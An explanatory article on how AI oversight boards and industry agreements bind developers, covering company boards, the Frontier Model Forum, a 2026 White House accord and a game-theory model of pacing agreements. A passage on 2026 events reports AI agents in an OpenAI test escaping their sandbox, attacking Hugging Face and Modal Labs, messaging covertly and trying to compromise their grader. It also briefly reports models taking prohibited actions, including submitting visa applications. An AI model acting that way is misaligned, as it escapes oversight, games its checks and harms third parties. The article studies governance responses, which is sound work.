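# How multi-party AI oversight boards reach binding decisions: structure, confidentiality and trust

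## What is a multi-party AI oversight board, and what makes a decision binding?

An AI oversight board is a standing group of people with a stated role in judging or restraining what one or more AI developers do. It is multi-party when more than one organisation has a say in its decisions. The developers concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. In 2026 they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and that year the heads of at least two of them said the industry may have to slow down.

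Some boards only advise, while others make binding decisions. A decision is binding if members carry it out even when they would have preferred a different one, because of law, contract, penalties or the value of staying in the group. A board whose members have only ever agreed to do what they already planned has not yet bound anyone, regardless of its charter.

### Three kinds of board

The most common arrangement is an internal committee of a company's directors or senior staff, which must, for example, approve a new model before release. It has good access to information, but the company's directors or owners can replace its members. An outside board attached to one company is made up of people who do not work there. They review the company's choices under a charter, often one that the company wrote and pays for. They can speak more freely than an internal committee, but they have authority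 over only that company. A joint body, or consortium, is an organisation whose members are competing companies.

Only a joint body can restrain several rivals with one decision, but it also has the least inherent power to enforce that decision. A company can dismiss staff who ignore its internal committee, but members of a consortium can leave if they dislike a ruling, which is much of the reason competitors are hard to bind.

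### Four sources of binding force

Bank supervision, for example, gets its force from statute. Supervisors work inside large banks, examine their records and tell them what to change, and a bank that refuses faces a government penalty. Karpf (2026) argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the supervisors have an effect only because of that penalty. A legislature could treat AI developers in the same way. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a legal mandate to temporarily stop improving frontier models, which the government might enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on running models they have already trained. Statute can also give force to the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency.

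A contract is binding because courts can enforce it. For example, two developers might each promise to pay the other a fixed sum if they train a model without an agreed safety test. If one owes the sum and doesn't pay, the other can sue. A forfeitable deposit shortens the process because each member gives money to a third party in advance and loses it if an arbitrator finds a breach. However, courts enforce only lawful contracts, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could regard an agreement among developers to slow down as an illegal restriction of output.

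A group can also bind its members by controlling something they need. A stock exchange can suspend trading in the shares of a company that files its accounts late, and few listed companies will risk that. A joint body of AI developers would have similar power over its members if it issued a safety certificate that large customers or insurers required, or ran computing facilities that its members shared. It would lose that power if members could get the same thing elsewhere.

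The remaining source of binding force is the parties' own interest in keeping the agreement alive, which needs no outside enforcer. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road agree to close at night. Drivers fill up by day instead, and both owners save the wages of a night shift. Either owner could take customers from the other by opening alone, but the other would notice within a day and open too. Both would then be paying for a night shift to sell the same amount of fuel. Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement because each party keeps it to avoid being left worse off.

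Whether such an agreement holds depends largely on two quantities. The detection lag is how long the other parties take to learn of a breach. It is one day for the petrol stations and could be months for a training run inside a private data centre. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period's gains relative to this period's. A company that expects this year's model to settle the whole contest has a low discount factor, so the threat of losing next year's cooperation will not worry it much.

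### Reaching an agreement and keeping it

Getting the companies to agree involves two separate problems, which a scheme described in Lawfare illustrates. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. Work resumes when the developers have investigated the danger and met defined safety thresholds.

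To reach that agreement, the companies would have to settle which capabilities count as dangerous, what score counts as a failure, how alike two models must be to count as similar, and what would allow work to restart. Negotiating these terms takes time, technical knowledge and some willingness to compromise. Keeping the agreement is harder in a different way, because a developer whose model fails must report the failure even though staying silent would be easier, and its rivals must then stop work on their own models, which have not failed anything. Compliance therefore requires monitoring and some penalty for a company that cheats.

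The two tasks can also conflict. Competitors will sign a vague text more readily than a precise one, but nobody can prove a breach of a promise to act "responsibly". Numerical commitments are easier to police, but competitors may never sign them. Alaga and Schuett offer several versions of their scheme with different levels of commitment. In the purely voluntary version, each company decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. Rivals could adopt that version quickly because it contains almost nothing that a member could break.

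### Leader negotiation and formal procedure

The ways groups reach decisions range from leader negotiation to formal procedure. In leader negotiation, the few people who can commit their organisations bargain in private, usually over repeated meetings. Five chief executives who dine together every month and settle what each company will do are close to this end of the range. In formal procedure, written rules set who sits on the body, what it may decide, how votes count and how appeals run. The rules might require a supermajority, which is a set share of votes above one half, such as two thirds or four fifths.

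Most real bodies mix the two. The United Nations Charter fixes the Security Council's fifteen seats, the nine votes that a resolution needs and the veto of the five permanent members, but diplomats usually work out the text in closed consultations before anyone votes. In this kind of confidential deliberation, members keep their discussions and bargaining secret, which is different from hiding what they do. For example, a joint body of AI developers could close its meetings to outsiders and still open each member's training runs to inspection.

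### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, could exploit software flaws. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their sealed environment, and some 95 percent of them were running an unreleased OpenAI research model. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that they broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced a pause in model training. Between July and the end of November, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic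 delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported models that took unplanned or prohibited actions during tests, so far without significant consequences.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch on July 28 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked only for the means to slow development if that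 ever became necessary, which the letter called "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as the blogger thezvi noted a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow the growth of capabilities now, and he gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater capabilities could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not ask for a halt to training. He proposed three steps:

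1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and practices, who check whether it follows its own safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

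Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once, because a company can admit assessors without asking its competitors. It could not do the same with limits on the rate of progress, because those require coordination with other developers. Amodei wrote that some forms of such coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support".

The replies came within hours. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk also backed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. That would not address the danger that worried Amodei most, since the July agents were running inside OpenAI's own tests and most of them used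 a model that no customer had seen. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation. All four leaders had spoken in favour of pacing, but none had accepted a limit that another could hold him to.

### Why one company's restraint does not restrain its rivals

Anthropic provided a test case on November 30, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as calling the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

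A developer that delays alone can postpone a capability by no more than the length of its lead, and each week it waits weakens its competitive position. Suppose the leading developer is thirteen weeks ahead of the next. If it alone waits six weeks, the most advanced capabilities arrive six weeks later, and it loses nearly half its lead. If it waits thirty weeks, they arrive only thirteen weeks later, because the runner-up delivers them on its original schedule.

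Amodei concedes, however, that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field, so a leader that slows may take some pressure off the others. The disadvantage of slowing isn't always visible, either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, and the company continued smaller-scale research during the delay. But the delay didn't oblige competitors to do anything. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement a few hours after the announcement that instead discussed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

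Amodei has long held that good conduct can spread without compulsion, in what he calls a "race to the top". He says job candidates who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then adopt it. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits that account. But a developer gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by losing its lead, and even this promise has proved awkward to keep in full. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, and the White House accord that developers signed in September recommends similar steps. However, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the developers are giving evaluators less than employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

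The critics of the plan doubt the companies for opposite reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, fears that a joint body would bind its members too loosely. The article asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it called for a slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* expects the rules to bind everyone outside the body, burdening newcomers and protecting the incumbents.

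Amodei's September essay calls regulation of all US frontier developers the most effective method, "as that covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". By November he was arguing that a single company that does not comply could endanger the public, according to the summary in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that laws are slow and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should work together on standards in the meantime. Until a statute exists, the authority of a joint body set up for that purpose would have to come from contracts, from something its members need, or from their own interest in keeping the arrangement going.

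## What have AI developers' boards been able to decide so far?

Since 2014, AI developers have set up or joined about ten bodies whose stated job was to judge or restrain them. Several had considerable formal powers, but few have ever made a company do something it did not want to do. The one board that made a decision with serious consequences for its company, OpenAI's in November 2023, reversed it within five days. The joint bodies have avoided a similar defeat mainly because none of them can yet give its members orders.

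### Boards of a single company

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014, and DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board as part of the deal. The Economist's sister magazine, 1843, reported in 2019 that the two sides had signed an agreement that gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Google did not publish the names of the board's members.

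Accounts of the board describe only one meeting, which Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, the attendees included Larry Page (then head of Google), Eric Schmidt, Hassabis and the investor Reid Hoffman. Musk's chief of staff told Isaacson that Musk thought the board was a sham and that Google's people did not intend to limit their own power. By December, Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of a new rival, OpenAI.

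The board's main power would have started only when DeepMind produced AGI, so Google lost nothing by letting the board lapse before then. The board's secrecy made this easier because outsiders could not tell whether it was meeting. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2021 Google ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence, and DeepMind told its staff that a council of mostly Google executives would review its work.

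In March 2019 Google also tried a public board, naming eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council that could only give advice. One member resigned, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, the president of a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council in early April, about a week after announcing it.

OpenAI's directors had far stronger powers in 2023. OpenAI was a charity that controlled a profit-making company, and the charity's directors chose their own successors. Investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and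 Helen Toner. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

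The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but no way to make the decision last. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not obliged them to dismiss him. But most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who would soon be able to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and Microsoft had offered them a place to do the same work. If the directors had persisted, they would have kept control of a company that had lost most of its staff.

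The way the board acted probably made things worse. WilmerHale found that the directors had moved quickly and had not conducted a full inquiry, warned important partners or let Altman answer their concerns. If the board had given employees concrete reasons, it might have kept more of their support, though the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given employees reasons to oppose it. The dismissal did have some lasting effect, since Altman returned without a board seat and got one back only when the review ended.

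When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained safety commitments, including one that a Safety and Security Committee of the charity's board could stop the release of a model. This gave the committee's directors more outside support, because the attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI ignored the committee. Employees could still leave, but that would not undo a state's objection.

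Anthropic relies instead on an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined the trust in October 2026. Its other members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

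Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would choose their own successors. It also said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Unless shareholders did this, the trustees could appoint directors who would block a release that management wanted. But a new majority of directors could not make employees stay, which is the same difficulty OpenAI's board faced.

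Meta's Oversight Board has issued more binding decisions than any other body of this kind. It has about twenty members, mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, and a trust that Meta endowed pays for its work. Meta cannot dismiss a member over a ruling. The board decides whether particular posts and accounts on Meta's platforms should stay up, and Meta has promised to carry out each ruling unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta only has to reply to these publicly. It has no authority over how Meta trains or releases AI models.

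A 2023 case from Cambodia shows the difference between a ruling and a recommendation by Meta's Oversight Board. Hun Sen, then prime minister, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta took the video down as the board ordered, but declined its recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Two years earlier, the company had asked the board to judge its indefinite suspension of Donald Trump. The board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend him but told the company to set a definite penalty within six months, and it chose a two-year suspension.

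Meta has accepted some of the policy advice as well. After the board criticised Meta's rule on altered videos in February 2024, the company announced that it would label a wider range of AI-generated material. But in January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, which affected far more posts than any ruling had. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

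Meta follows the rulings on single items partly because anyone can check whether a post is still up, so disobedience would be noticed almost immediately. Each ruling also costs Meta very little. A board could give the same kind of yes-or-no answer on the release of an AI model, and the public could easily see whether the developer had obeyed, but obeying might cost the developer billions of dollars.

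### Panels that Microsoft and OpenAI created by contract

People from Microsoft and OpenAI once sat on a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve major model releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first disputed his account, then conceded that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand and said the board had approved the test later.

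Approving the test afterwards was the easiest choice for both companies. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and computing power, and OpenAI supplied Microsoft with models. A serious penalty would have endangered that relationship as well as the search engine trial. Companies that depend on each other this heavily have good reasons to keep their overall agreement, but also to overlook a single breach of it.

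In October 2025 the same companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Before this agreement, OpenAI's own board would have decided whether the company had reached AGI, so one party to the contract could have ended a large part of it alone. The announcement did not name the experts or explain who would choose them.

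The panel seems to have lost its purpose before hearing a case. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement so that the revenue payments run until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how OpenAI's technology progresses. A court could have enforced the panel's finding against either company, but the two companies were still free to agree that they no longer needed one.

### The Frontier Model Forum

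Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Representatives of the member companies make up its governing board, and an executive director runs its daily operations. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and managing dangerous capabilities and supports safety research. It cannot stop a release or fine a member, and any member may leave. Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

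The Forum's most concrete achievement is an agreement on sharing information, which all its members had signed by March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. If one developer discovers a way of wording requests that gets its model to help make a pathogen, it can warn the others, who then check whether the same method works on their models. The warning reveals a weakness to competitors, but the developer can expect useful warnings in return, and members can share less with a company that only receives warnings.

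Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to exchange evidence about Chinese companies that trained models on the outputs of American ones. All three had a commercial interest in stopping this, so cooperating on it was easy. Their cooperation is weak evidence of whether a member would report a failure of its own that might delay its next product.

### The White House accord

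The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has a somewhat different membership. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The list therefore includes Musk's company, which had stayed out of the Forum, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, in which each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

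1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
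4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The controls apply during training as well as after release, which is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests. However, none of the four layers limits how quickly a company may increase its models' capabilities. Amodei had asked for such a limit seventeen days earlier.

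The accord is also mostly a set of similar promises by six companies to supervise themselves. Each company forms its own team, picks its own auditor and fills the committee from its own directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single testing method. Together, the companies promise only to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. The accord gives none of them a right to inspect another or to vote on what another does.

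Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the commitments. Trump was the one who called them "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the accord as a start, and according to its text, turning the steps into law "may make sense" later. Legislation could take a long time, because Congress is at an impasse and Trump opposes it.

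The accord is voluntary, but it may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can sue companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that publishing the commitments could therefore let the FTC punish a developer that breaks them. The case would be fairly simple if a company falsely announced that an independent auditor had checked its controls. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, because nobody has said what the word requires or which agency would judge it.

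Companies may also comply because they are unsure what the government would do if they didn't. The Cato Institute asks whether sanctions would be only financial or could include using export controls to force a product off the market. It says the government has already used such controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. TechCentral describes a shutdown of Fable 5 as proof that Washington can switch off a leading model overnight. These precedents give developers a reason to keep even a voluntary promise to the White House. But the threat is a poor substitute for a rule, because officials can use it at will and could punish a company that kept the accord as easily as one that broke it. The Cato Institute considers that much latitude "ripe for abuse".

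It also raises the problem of companies that have not signed. A new frontier developer would have no obligations under the accord unless courts came to treat its terms as the industry's standard of care, which could take years of litigation. Smaller companies might end up following rules they had no part in writing.

On October 4, Trump announced a government counterpart to the arrangement, a "Super Intelligence Force" to be headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Duball noticed that five days earlier Trump had left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors. The task force took its first "action" after an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It also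 told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on three subjects, including the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The companies have no seats on the task force and cannot outvote its members. The government could give it the job of enforcing the accord, but so far its influence comes mainly from the officials who lead it.

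On December 3, members of the task force met the signatories and set the first deadlines. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. CNA (2026), citing the White House statement, reports that by December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

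Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It does in one respect, because "robust internal controls" are hard to test, but on New Year's Day anyone can ask a signatory to name its auditor. The deadlines carry no penalties, and a company could meet them all with a small team and a lenient auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair because each company may choose its own auditor.

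Some developers have made broader promises elsewhere. BetaKit describes a "Paris call for AI safety and security" signed by six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the text. Developers can also pick the pledges that suit them. Google and Meta have joined the accord, which lets them choose their own auditors, but have not signed the Paris call, which includes the promise to shut systems down.

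### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The proposal closest to a real joint regulator began with Hassabis, who in July 2026 called for a body that would test frontier models before release. Its model would be FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American brokerage firms under government oversight. AI developers would pay for the body, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US market, wherever the developer was based.

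Under that plan, the body's decisions would eventually bind frontier developers because none of them could give up American customers. Until then, Hassabis relied on prestige. He told Axios, according to TechCentral, that companies would want the "frontier" label because having to take the tests would show that they mattered. A company might submit a model for the prestige, but prestige would give it less reason to delay a release if the model failed.

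The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day. Amodei agreed with its direction but preferred a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with statutory power to block unsafe models. The plan left open how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026)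 reports that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

The Authority is therefore best regarded as a plan. One aggregator site claimed that it formally launched in October, but that is hard to reconcile with the timetable that people at the companies gave in late September. Amodei's November call for joint standards also suggests that it was not yet running. A published charter and membership list would be much better evidence of a launch.

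The companies had wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to later reports that Stan cites, the Authority would write the rules for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, but nobody has yet said publicly how it would enforce them. Without the government, it also lacks the power to keep models that fail Hassabis's tests off the US market, a power that would have made the tests compulsory.

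Certifying auditors could give the Authority some of that power back. Every signatory of the White House accord needs an external auditor, and a certificate from the Authority would be one answer to Desai's question. How much power this gave the Authority would depend on whether large customers or insurers insisted on certified audits. But the signatories are due to hire their auditors by December 31, quite possibly before the Authority exists, and some may be reluctant to replace them afterwards.

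The Authority's membership is another weakness. Meta and xAI signed the accord but are not among the Authority's three founders, and neither is Microsoft. If these companies stay out, the Authority's members would accept tests and delays that some of their strongest competitors avoid. If they join, they will want a say in rules the founders have already drafted. Hassabis may also no longer be able to commit Google himself. He stepped down from running its AI efforts in August, now chairs Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

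Smaller developers object for a different reason. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Whether competition law would allow three rivals to set such rules is a separate question. A majority of independent experts on the board, as Hassabis proposed, would partly answer Gomez's objection. It would also make the Authority harder for its founders to control, so whether they accept such a majority will show how far they want the Authority to bind them.

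### The bodies by source of binding force

None of these bodies yet controls anything a developer needs. Most are based on company law, a contract or a public promise.

| Source of binding force | Body | Who sits on it | What it may decide | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company law | OpenAI's board, 2023 | Six directors, who chose their own successors | Could dismiss the chief executive | Dismissed him, then took him back within five days |
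| Company law, with commitments to two states | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the charity | Can stop a model's release | Has had this backing since October 2025 |
| Company law | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside trustees | Can appoint a majority of directors | A shareholder supermajority can change its powers |
| Contract | DeepMind's ethics board | Members whom Google did not name | Would have controlled AGI | One reported meeting, in 2015 |
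| Contract | Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | People from both companies | Approved major releases | Microsoft ran a test first and got approval later |
| Contract | Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI panel | Independent experts | Would have verified a claim of AGI | A new agreement in April 2026 appears to have made it unnecessary |
| Public promise by one company | Meta's Oversight Board | About twenty outside members | Rules on single posts and accounts | Meta carries out rulings but can decline policy advice |
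| Public promise, with possible FTC action | White House accord | Six companies, each with its own auditor and board committee | Each company supervises itself | First deadline is December 31, 2026 |
| Members' own interest | Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Shares information and publishes guidance | Members have exchanged warnings about copying by outsiders |
| Not yet settled | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Three founding companies | Would set testing and reporting standards and certify auditors | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
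| None, advice only | Google's external advisory council, 2019 | Eight outsiders | Could advise Google | Google dissolved it after about a week |

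## When will rival companies keep an agreement that no court enforces?

No joint body can yet give its members orders, and a court might not enforce a pacing contract, so an agreement on pacing would have to be self-enforcing, at least at first. Some leaders say they would welcome one. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is hard.

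Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives a fairly exact condition for such an agreement to hold, based on the detection lag and the discount factor.

### The compliance condition

Suppose a few developers agree to limit the computing power they use to train new models. A member earns c per month if everyone complies. A member that secretly breaches the limit earns d, because it pulls ahead of its compliant rivals. Once the others find out, they abandon the limit too, and every member earns p from then on. The amounts rank d > c > p, so a member earns the most by cheating while the others comply and the least in an open race.

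Let c = 6, d = 10 and p = 2. If all the others race, a member that keeps to the limit earns less than the 2 it would get by racing too, say 0. So once the agreement has collapsed, no member has a reason to return to the limit alone.

If the agreement lasted only one month, every member would breach it and hope to earn 10 instead of 6. Over many months, the result depends on the discount factor, written δ. A dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, a dollar in two months is worth δ², and so on. Complying forever is therefore worth

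c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ).

A breach that stays hidden for L months brings in d in each of those months and p in every later one, which is worth

[d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L]/(1 − δ).

Compliance pays when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives

δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The top of the fraction is what a member gains each month by cheating, and the bottom is what it loses each month after the agreement collapses. Here the fraction is 4/8, or 0.5. On the left, δ^L is today's value of a dollar received when the others discover the breach. The member complies if that dollar is worth at least 50 cents today.

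| Detection lag | Lowest discount factor at which a member complies | Highest monthly chance of the contest ending that compliance can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 months | 0.79 | 21% |
| 6 months | 0.89 | 11% |

The last column matters because ordinary interest rates would hardly threaten such an agreement. A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year has a monthly discount factor of about 0.992. With these payoffs, it would comply even if it could hide a breach for seven years. AI developers are different because they may expect the contest to end. If a company sees a 30 percent chance each month that somebody will take a decisive lead, after which the agreement is worthless, its monthly discount factor can't be above 0.7. Even that limit understates how hard compliance is to sustain, because a company that cheats is also more likely to take the lead,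 which raises d.

Pacing is therefore harder to enforce if developers soon expect recursive self-improvement, which is one of Amodei's two reasons for pacing. That expectation could also make an open race look more dangerous, which would make pacing easier to enforce. If p were −6 instead of 2, the fraction would fall to 4/16. A member with a discount factor of 0.7 would then comply with a three-month lag, which it would not do in the original example.

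Some researchers doubt that the payoffs rank this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be overestimated, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If racing is dangerous enough to the company itself, d is lower than c and no company is tempted to cheat on a pause that the others are keeping. Members would then mainly need assurance that the others had stopped, and penalties would matter less.

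Permanent collapse also punishes the innocent members, who each give up 4 a month. They might prefer to forgive, and a member that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. A shorter punishment can work if detection is quick. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a one-month lag, two months of open racing make the cheat lose 4 × (0.7 + 0.49), or about 4.8, which is more than the 4 it gained. With a three-month lag, even permanent collapse fails to deter cheating, because 0.7³ is only 0.34.

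### Deposits that a cheat would lose

A deposit that a member forfeits when its breach is discovered can close that gap. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a three-month lag before discovery, complying is worth 20 and breaching about 24.2. Forfeiting the deposit after three months has a present cost of 0.343 times the deposit. The deposit must therefore be at least 12.2, roughly two months' profit under the agreement, to offset the 4.2 gain from breaching.

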